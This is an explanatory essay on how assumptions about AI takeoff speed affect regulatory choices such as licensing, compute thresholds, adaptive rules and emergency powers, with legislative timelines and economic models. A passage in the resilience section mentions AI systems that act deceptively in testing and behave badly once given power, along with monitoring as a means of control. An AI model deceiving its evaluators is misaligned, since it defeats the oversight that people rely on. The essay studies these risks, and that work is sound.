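# How assumptions about AI takeoff speed change which regulatory designs make sense

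## What takeoff speed means, and the main kinds of rule

AI takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Writers have considered timescales from minutes to centuries, and much of the disagreement about how governments should regulate AI comes from differing assumptions about this speed. People who expect takeoff to last decades can let courts, agencies and legislatures respond to problems as they appear, while those who expect it to last weeks will want rules in force before it begins. Proposals therefore range from strengthening existing law to banning some kinds of development in advance.

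Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at roughly human level, and superintelligence usually means AI far beyond that level. Neither term has a settled definition, which causes some of the problems described below.

### Timelines, continuity and diffusion

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is separate from takeoff speed, since a person can expect AGI in two years and superintelligence thirty years after that. A timeline also means little until the forecaster names the endpoint, which is why people in the field like to ask "timelines to what?", as Multiplier observed in June 2026. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task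 and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates look outdated now, but the 69 years between them show how much a timeline can depend on the endpoint.

Continuity describes whether growth passes through intermediate levels or jumps over them. The research group AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If a score has risen by one point a year and a single advance adds ten points, that is a ten-year discontinuity. Nuclear weapons brought a discontinuity in explosive power. Such jumps are rare across technologies, and AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing argument that AI would be an exception, though it left the question open.

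Continuous growth can still be fast. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* sketches all four combinations of slow or fast and continuous or discontinuous growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast, continuous growth to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 1 on the day a bill is introduced in parliament, and the law comes into force 24 months later. If the index doubles every twelve months, the law will apply to AI four times as capable as the AI its drafters studied. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before it (twelve months, then six, then three), the index follows the curve 24/(24 − t), where t is the number of months since the bill was introduced.

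| Months since the bill's introduction | Index, doubling every 12 months | Index, each doubling twice as quick as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 23.25 | 3.8 | 32 |

The accelerating curve has no jumps. It lies slightly below the steady curve for the first year, and a committee that checked the index at month 12 would get the same number from both. Nearly all of the accelerating curve's growth then comes in the last six months before the law takes effect. No real quantity grows without limit, and a shortage of chips or data would flatten the curve at some point, but smooth growth alone does not guarantee that a legislature will have time to act.

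Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use by people and organisations. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in products that many people use; and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between these moments vary widely. American factories took two to four decades after first adopting electricity to show productivity gains across the sector, but software can reach users quickly, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million within two months.

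Takeoff can therefore be fast even while diffusion is slow. A company could make very rapid progress internally while the economy outside carried on as usual, and regulators who watched only economic statistics would miss it. At the other end of the debate, the essay *AGI is not a milestone* treats slow diffusion as the decisive fact. It argues that no single capability threshold has special significance and that reaching AGI would have no immediate effect on the world.

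### What counts as slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which no one alive has seen in the world economy, so even a "slow" takeoff would be very dramatic. Under Bostrom's time-based definitions, a change that unfolds over a few years would count as moderate, so people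 who expect the same future can still disagree about whether to call it slow.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the general form of Christiano's test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. It found two apparent failures, both long before the Industrial Revolution, which counts as slow under the test. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having previously doubled within any 4,000-year period. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, most likely without an earlier doubling within a 24,000-year period, although the records for that time are sparse.

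A takeoff that counts as slow under this test may still give a regulator little warning. A worked example in *a slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, that AI output triples every year, and that human output stays at 100. In the year AI output reaches 100, total output is 200, and a year later it is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. In the four years before that doubling, total output grows by 2, 7, 20 and then 50 percent. It almost doubles over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet four years before the economy doubles in a single year, the growth figures look normal.

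In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. For regulation, this measure has an advantage over Christiano's because it tracks what AI could do, whether or not businesses have adopted it, but it is harder to observe.

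### How AI research could speed itself up

The main reason to expect a quick takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do that research faster. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people could keep it under control.

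The process can begin before a machine like Good's exists. A company's best model takes over part of the work of building the next one, such as writing code or running experiments, so the company finishes the next model sooner. That model is better at research, so it takes over a larger share of the work, and the company builds the following model faster still. Early forms of this already exist. In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was instrumental in creating itself.

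Bostrom put the dynamics into a simple equation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Before AI contributes much, the effort comes from people and grows only as fast as companies hire. After what Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain in its ability helps produce the next. The AI's ability then grows at an accelerating rate unless recalcitrance rises to match.

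The feedback is weak at first. The same guide gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's staff spend half a percent of their working time searching, this saves them 0.05 percent of their time, and the next improvement arrives barely sooner. The size of the speed-up depends on how much of the whole job the tool can do. Suppose AI does its share of research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Automating half the work then doubles the speed of research, automating 90 percent multiplies it by ten, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by a hundred. Under this assumption, most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so a laboratory could go from a modest speed-up to an enormous one with little visible change in the share of its work that AI does.

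The arithmetic leaves out the steps that more intelligence cannot speed up. Experiments need chips, which have to be made in factories. New ideas may also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Sarma and colleagues describe a view that such bottlenecks could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. Christiano's view lies between this and an intelligence explosion. He expects AI that speeds up research slightly to come first, followed by AI that speeds it up modestly and then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage.

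### Why the same timeline can support opposite policies

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that takeoff speed now accounts for much of the disagreement about AI risk. Ten years ago, people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Today, even many people who doubt that AI threatens human survival expect something they would call AGI within a decade, and the disagreement is over what happens after that.

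To illustrate the difference, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a fast-takeoff view, AI spends some months improving itself while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On a slow-takeoff view, the feedback loop also needs robots and automated factories, so the change builds up over several years and people can see it coming. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research modestly faster or merely keep it from stagnating.

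Two legislators who both accept the 2028 date can still disagree about takeoff speed, and therefore about the value of delay. One expects a fast takeoff, in which a six-month lead in AI might give a country a lead of centuries in weapons, and a mistake in a single model might be impossible to correct. For this legislator, a delay of even a year or two is very valuable. The other expects AI to help sustain economic growth of about 2 percent a year. For this legislator, the same delay postpones useful products and prevents few harms that ordinary law could not deal with afterwards.

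Loose definitions of AGI obscure this further. Cotra points out that people with the shortest timelines tend to have a weaker form of AGI in mind, which makes the distance from AGI to superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition. Some people also welcome short timelines because they want a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that coordinating to go slowly through the dangerous period may be easier now than later, because only a handful of companies work at the frontier today.

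Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises held in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. This is some evidence that these assumptions affect real advice. But takeoff speed alone does not settle policy, because a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently.

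### Four kinds of rule

Most proposals combine a few legal devices, which differ in the moment at which they act.

Licensing forbids training, using or releasing a model until an authority approves it, much as drug regulators must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. The requirement applies before training or before release, depending on how the legislature writes it. The authority can act without waiting for harm, but licensing delays every applicant, including those whose models would have been harmless.

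A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in individual operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. It usually applies before training, because a developer can estimate in advance how much computation a training run needs. The threshold only determines who must report, run tests or apply for a licence. Sarma and colleagues consider such measures relatively easy to observe and administer but crude, because the same amount of computation can produce models of different ability and companies can arrange their work to stay under the threshold.

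Adaptive rules let a government change its requirements as evidence arrives, including evidence of harm. A legislature may delegate updates to an agency, give a law an expiry date to force itself to reconsider it, or specify in advance an event that will trigger stricter duties. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should prompt governments to reassess their plans: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

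Emergency powers let an authority order a model or training run stopped immediately, without following the ordinary procedure. They are used during a crisis, when a model is already causing serious harm or seems about to. They are useful only if the authority can notice the crisis in time and knows which company and data centre to contact.

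## Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and serious harm from it. Response time is the time from that sign until a rule addressing the capability is in force. If response time is shorter than warning time, a government can wait for the sign and then legislate. Otherwise, the harm comes before the rule, so the government needs the rule, or at least a legal power to impose one quickly, before the sign appears.

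A faster takeoff leaves less warning time. The faster AI progresses, the fewer months pass between a model that finds a few software flaws with an expert's help and one that can break into a power grid alone. Parikh argues in *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* that a pause in AI development is more likely to work if takeoff is slow enough for governments to enact one before a catastrophe. A jump in capabilities could remove the warning altogether. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that capabilities could suddenly exceed whatever safeguards and governance exist at the time.

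A response that takes longer than the warning time is less of a problem when society can recover from the harm. If a recruitment tool discriminates for two years before a law stops it, the law still protects everyone who applies for a job afterwards. The case for making rules in advance is strongest for irreversible harms, and people disagree about how many AI harms are irreversible.

Response time covers four steps. First, someone with authority has to notice the warning sign and accept that it is one. Next, a legislature has to agree on a law. Agencies and companies then have to implement it by writing standards, hiring staff and changing procedures. Finally, a regulator has to enforce it, since a company can ignore a duty that nobody checks.

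### How long governments have taken

The EU's AI Act took 37 months to legislate. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the Council's own position to December 2022, its deal with the European Parliament to December 2023 and final approval to 21 May 2024. The Act entered into force that August. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, but enforcement of both began only on 2 August 2026, 18 months after the prohibitions took effect. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted in July that most member states were not on track to set up their market surveillance authorities by the August deadline.

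The start dates for the Act's "high-risk" rules, which cover sensitive uses such as recruitment, have also moved. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), gives the original start as 2 August 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices and lifts, the start moved from August 2027 to August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Council approved these postponements on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the stand-alone rules were due to apply.

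The same amending law contains a much quicker response. On 7 May 2026 negotiators for the Council and Parliament agreed to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, and the ban applied from 2 December, less than seven months later. The AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices, so legislators only had to add to it.

California moved faster than the EU. SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish their safety plans, was introduced on 7 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The legislature passed the bill on 13 September, the governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. But Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces the effort back to February 2024, when the same senator introduced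 SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Counting from the earlier bill roughly doubles the response time.

The quickest recent case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose release it limited because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes alarm in Washington and says the White House reversed course to support some safety measures. President Trump put off signing a draft executive order on 21 May, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*, and signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation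 and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was final, but the White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

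| Measure | Start of the count | End of the count | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Mythos Preview announcement, 7 April 2026 | Signature, 2 June 2026 | 8 weeks |
| The order's voluntary testing framework | Mythos Preview announcement, 7 April 2026 | Final version, by 3 August 2026 | 17 weeks |
| SB 53 | Introduction, 7 January 2025 | Entry into force, 1 January 2026 | Just under 12 months |
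| SB 1047, then SB 53 | Introduction of SB 1047, February 2024 | Entry into force of SB 53, 1 January 2026 | About 23 months |
| AI Act: first prohibitions | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Application, 2 February 2025 | 45 months |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Start of enforcement, 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
| AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Application, 2 December 2027 | 79 months |
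| AI Act: high-risk AI in products | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | Application, 2 August 2028 | 87 months |

These figures are not quite comparable. The count for the laws starts when someone introduced a bill, so it omits the time it took to notice a problem and draft a remedy. The count for the executive order starts with a public sign of danger, but only because Anthropic chose to disclose what the model could do. It omits any months when the capability existed inside the company and nobody outside knew of it.

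The eight weeks also produced much less than a law. In that time, the president could only direct agencies to use powers and budgets they already had. The order leaves participation to the developers, so the response is not yet complete under the strict definition of response time, which requires a rule in force. Executive orders can also be undone quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an earlier order on AI safety, signed in October 2023, was rescinded in January 2025.

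### What can happen during the delay

Suppose a legislature passes a law that takes effect 18 months later, which is the delay in the proposed SAFE AI Act and also the gap between the AI Act's first prohibitions and their enforcement. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours (the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time) and that this figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. Eighteen months contain five such doublings, so the time horizon would grow 32-fold before the law applied to anyone. Slower doubling makes a large difference:

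| Doubling time | Time horizon when the law takes effect | Time taken by three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About 860 hours | 10.8 months |
| 7 months | About 160 hours | 21 months |
| 12 months | About 76 hours | 36 months |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, the drafters would have studied models that could do three or four days' work. By the time their law took effect, models would be able to do a little under two weeks' work at the slowest rate, and about five months' work at the fastest. A rule that assumes a person will check results every few days might still make sense at the slowest rate but would be meaningless at the fastest.

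For the last column, suppose purely for illustration that serious harm follows three doublings after the first clear sign of danger. A law moving at SB 53's pace would arrive about a month too late at the fastest rate and nine months early at the middle one. A law moving at the pace of the AI Act's first prohibitions would be late in all three cases. An executive order on the Mythos timetable would be in time in all three, if its measures were strong enough to prevent the harm.

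The extrapolation has several limits. A doubling time describes past progress, and it changes; METR's estimate in March 2025 was about seven months. Progress could slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up further if AI takes over more of the research. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, and nobody knows how well the results apply to work where success is harder to check. Measuring an 860-hour time horizon would require comparisons with people who spend months on a single task, so the measurements may become unreliable before the trend does. Task length is also only loosely connected to danger. A model might be able to break into an important system at a time horizon of 20 hours, or still be unable to do so at 2,000 hours.

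Response time also varies. Alarm makes governments act faster, as it did in Washington in 2026, while lobbying and elections slow them down. The calculation is most useful for ruling out designs that could not work at a given takeoff speed, and is a poor guide to how much time a particular government will have.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments could legislate early in case warning time is too short, but they would then know less about the harms they are trying to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive.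 A long takeoff leaves a period in the middle when the evidence is fairly good and control is still fairly easy, but a short one may not. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can easily correct later.

People who plan for several possible takeoff speeds must also choose where to put their effort. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare takeoffs that last years or decades with takeoffs of months, weeks or days. They think a slow takeoff is more likely to go well. Researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern could grow to rival concern about climate change, with perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as before. Several developers would also probably reach advanced AI at around the same time, so a failure in any one system would matter less, though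 they leave open whether having many powerful actors is good overall.

Even people who expect a slow takeoff may do the most good by preparing for a fast one. Suppose a slow takeoff would prompt 100 units of safety work and a fast one only 10. One extra unit today adds 1 percent to the total in the slow case and 10 percent in the fast case. If the value of work is proportional to these percentages, and the chance of a fast takeoff is only one in five, preparing for it is still worth two and a half times as much as preparing for a slow one. The same reasoning applies to rules, because later legislatures will have time to write their own in a slow takeoff, while the only rules available in a fast one may be those already enacted.

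Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that an engineer working on a technical safety problem can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, but someone choosing an overall strategy cannot, because the strategy may itself change how fast takeoff is. Their example is AI modelled on the brain, which would be hard to understand. That is a reason to avoid it if takeoff will be fast, but it may also make the AI bad at redesigning itself, so developing it might make a fast takeoff less likely. Similarly, a law can lengthen warning time as well as shorten response time. A licensing requirement that delays each new model by six months gives everyone else six more months to prepare.

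How much governments must do in advance also depends on how hard alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, turns out to be. If ordinary training produces well-behaved systems, governments mainly have to keep people and AI systems to shared rules, much as they do with people now, and a fast takeoff leaves little for them to do. If known safety methods work but need careful application, governments have to make sure that every developer applies them before building the first very capable systems. If only methods that nobody has yet invented would work, such as a mathematical proof that a system is safe, governments have to stop anyone from building very capable systems. In a fast takeoff, they would have to do nearly all of that beforehand, through limits on compute and close monitoring, while in a slow one, policing might allow some AI research to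 continue safely.

A faster takeoff may well also make AI harder to keep safe, because a sudden jump in ability would probably break safety methods that developers had tested only on weaker systems. A government that fears a jump therefore has a second reason to act early, besides having less time to respond. Some measures are useful however fast takeoff is and however hard safety proves to be, including monitoring compute and capabilities, improving computer security at AI companies, and testing systems carefully.

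### Learning about harm through use

Early restrictions may also prevent regulators from finding out what the harms are. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) built an economic model in which waiting can be the less cautious choice.

In the model, a single planner decides how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit b per period. With probability μ the AI is harmful, and full use then also causes damage d per period, where d is larger than b. Use on a smaller scale reduces the benefit and the damage in proportion. The most important assumption is that, if the AI is harmful, the planner's chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the scale of use in that period, x, so the chance is zero without any use. If the planner discovers no harm, it lowers its estimated probability of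 harm from μ to μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx).

Suppose the planner can reverse adoption. Full use in the first period reveals for certain whether the AI is harmful, and the planner withdraws it if it is. The expected value, with δ as the discount applied to the second period, is

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

Full adoption is worthwhile when this is positive, which happens when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its expression for expected value gives a plus. The correction doesn't change the conclusion.) Without learning, the planner would adopt only if μ were below b/d, which is a lower threshold. So even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good on average may want to adopt it to learn whether it is harmful.

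Suppose b is 1, d is 3, δ is 0.9, and the probability of harm is 36 percent. Full adoption then brings an average loss of 0.08 in the first period. If the planner can withdraw a harmful technology, the second period brings an expected gain of 0.58, for a total of about 0.50. If adoption is permanent, full adoption loses 0.08 on average in both periods, for a total of about −0.15. The planner then does best by starting at a little under half scale, for an expected gain of about 0.05. Permanence thus reduces a strong case for full adoption to a weak case for a partial trial. Gans finds that, for an initially optimistic planner, permanence is a reason to go more slowly than if no learning were possible.

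The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm appears only in real use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) instead assumes that knowledge of the risks accumulates over time, and finds that adoption should be gradual. It also finds that if damage grows in proportion to productivity gains, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models regulators who can require limited trials before deciding whether to allow a system's general release.

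Which premise is right depends on the harm. Anthropic knew enough about Mythos Preview's hacking ability to hold the model back before general release, so that danger could be discovered without use across the whole economy. But no laboratory test could establish how years of access to AI affect students' motivation. Gans makes a similar distinction, thinking more of harms such as job losses and misinformation than of catastrophes from AGI.

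Gans also assumes a single planner, whereas real adoption depends on many companies and countries. In the model, damage is capped and stops when use stops, which excludes a catastrophe that outlasts the technology. The AI is also the same in both periods, so what the planner learns in the first still applies in the second. During a fast takeoff, those lessons might not apply, because developers could replace an AI system with a far more capable one before anyone had finished studying its effects.

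Gans also assumes a very short response time, because the planner can withdraw a harmful technology as soon as the second period begins. If withdrawal took the whole period, the harmful AI would stay in use until the end, and the "reversible" case would have the same value as the permanent one, which in the example above is −0.15 instead of 0.50. A government that cites this model to justify early adoption therefore needs to be able to act quickly when the harm appears. Gans mentions one way to build that ability, a proposal to license private regulators that would compete to meet government targets.

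### Rules that age during a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff looks easier to regulate, but it also gives the world more time to change before the danger arrives. By then, companies named in a law may no longer exist, developers may be building AI differently, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters want. People will be reluctant to restrict AI if the economy relies on it for everyday work. Years without a disaster may also persuade them that the early warnings were mistaken. On this view, someone who expects a slow takeoff has little reason to write rules now, because the rules will be obsolete by the time they are needed.

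The objection is sound for detailed rules, but a slow takeoff also gives legislators more chances to revise them. Suppose the danger is ten doublings away. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the danger arrives in three years, which is enough time to pass about three laws in succession at SB 53's pace. If each takes a year, there is time for ten. Legislators may not use those chances, because businesses that depend on AI by then will have a say in each revision. This is the half of Collingridge's dilemma in which a technology becomes harder to control as people come to depend on it.

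An agency with expert staff, a legal right to inspect, or a duty to report incidents can last even if it is created early, because it does not depend on a particular kind of AI. Technical definitions and fixed lists of uses become outdated much faster. For example, legislators were already amending the AI Act's high-risk rules before any company had to follow them.

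## Gradual change: resilience and existing law

If AI's effects take decades to arrive, governments can deal with most of them through existing institutions. The fullest case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that its effects depend on how people take it up, and that keeping control of it needs neither drastic policy nor a scientific breakthrough. Normal technologies can still have large effects, and they count electricity and the internet among them. They reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

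### The gap between capability and use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four steps: researchers invent the method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organisations change how they work. Each step takes time, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in how organisations work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that people should not become more sympathetic to their view when a new model disappoints, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough.

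They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are costly. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that complicated models can fail in ways that tests don't catch. A tool from the health-records company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already spotted.

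Learning is also slower when mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, surpassed people at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving allows more driving, which produces better data. That loop has taken more than two decades because developers cannot let cars learn by crashing.

Even where AI is harmless, people take time to change their habits. A survey found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are old, but the difference between having a tool and relying on it still matters. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute ChatGPT's 100 million users in two months to curious people trying the product, and say the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Long after OpenAI introduced its slower "thinking"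 models, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of paying users chose them on a given day, according to O'Reilly, a technology publisher.

More recent evidence suggests that AI can spread quickly even where mistakes are dangerous. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in high-stakes tasks, but they said the adoption rate should be monitored.

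They could answer that adoption figures often mix risky uses with routine ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. A power company might likewise use AI mainly for paperwork, but the Carnegie paper describes its use in infrastructure's core functions.

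### Why people might stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. They doubt that this will give AI systems the power to change the world around them, because organisations decide what each system may do. A company will try an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory.

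People can also keep control of an AI system without approving every action. Requiring approval each time would waste most of the benefit of automation. Engineers can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and give it access only to what its task requires. They can also add a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a preset limit, as regulators did for stock markets after the Flash Crash of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of human work.

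Companies often have commercial reasons to be careful. Among self-driving car developers, Waymo was cautious and took the lead. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these outcomes, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it. Their counterexample is social media, where harm from a feed is hard to trace to the recommendation algorithm, so companies had less reason to make feeds safe and regulators were slow to act.

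An AI system that behaves well during testing and badly once it has power is a difficult case for this account of control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an engineering problem because developers can detect it by examining a model's internal workings and by using other AI systems. This is convincing only if AI does not become far more capable than people assisted by AI.

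Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proves wrong, that could count against their view. They left military AI out of their analysis, so it offers little reassurance to a government worried about an arms race.

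### Resilience and rules that act after harm

Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect experts to agree about AI's risks, so they prefer policies that still help, or at least do no damage, if their own assumptions are wrong. One aim is to reduce uncertainty, which governments can do by funding research into how criminals use AI, requiring companies to report accidents, and protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers.

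Kapoor and Narayanan's main proposal is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. A resilient society prepares for attacks and accidents without trying to prevent the technology from spreading. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) gives examples. Governments can pay experts to look for security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and equipment as well as instructions, so governments can screen orders for synthetic biology products and track dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who do not use AI.

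Most resilience measures would be useful at any takeoff speed, but Narayanan and Kapoor identify some exceptions. Encouraging developers to release open models, for example, would promote competition and give defenders better tools, but it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to reverse them.

For harms that AI causes in a particular industry, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on that industry's existing regulator. Aviation regulators hold AI to the same safety standards as other equipment, so they can judge an autopilot without forecasting what frontier models will do in five years. Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of broader categories, because labelling all AI in insurance or hiring "high-risk" groups software that reads scanned forms with software that rejects applicants.

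Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, also influences companies before anything goes wrong. Suppose a fault in an AI product will cause $10 million of harm and a $2 million safeguard would prevent it. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will buy the safeguard. If victims can prove the cause of only a tenth of the harm, the developer expects to pay $1 million and saves money by leaving the fault in. Narayanan and Kapoor list uncertainty about causes among liability's main weaknesses. Another is that a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a catastrophe.

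Relying on existing law avoids the wait for new legislation, which is one of the slowest parts of response time. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, defends general principles such as compensation for injury and freedom of contract because they last and apply to everyone. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, points out that civil-rights law already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether by a person or an algorithm. On this view, the remaining work is enforcement. However, a court can take years to reach a judgment, and compensation is of little use when the harm is irreversible.

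Resilience is also slow to build, because a legislature has to provide money, several agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and utilities have to improve their own defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done too little of this work. If it takes ten years, resilience suits a takeoff that lasts decades much better than one that lasts two or three years.

### Why licensing looks costly

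Narayanan and Kapoor treat licensing, export controls and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as forms of nonproliferation, the attempt to limit how many people have a dangerous technology. Nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They think AI has no equivalent. The main techniques are public, training keeps getting cheaper, and rivals can match the best models within months. Criminals can also ignore a licensing law.

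Licensing might even help attackers. Suppose an authority takes six months to approve a model that is good at finding software flaws, and an unlicensed developer abroad releases an equally good one after four months. For the next two months, attackers can use the foreign model, while a hospital that obeys the law may have nothing as good for checking its own systems.

The drawbacks of licensing are greater if only a few companies can qualify for a licence. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it, much as shared flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread between computers in the 2000s. Only the licensed companies' own staff would have the access needed for some kinds of safety research. Governments might also neglect other defences because they trusted licensing.

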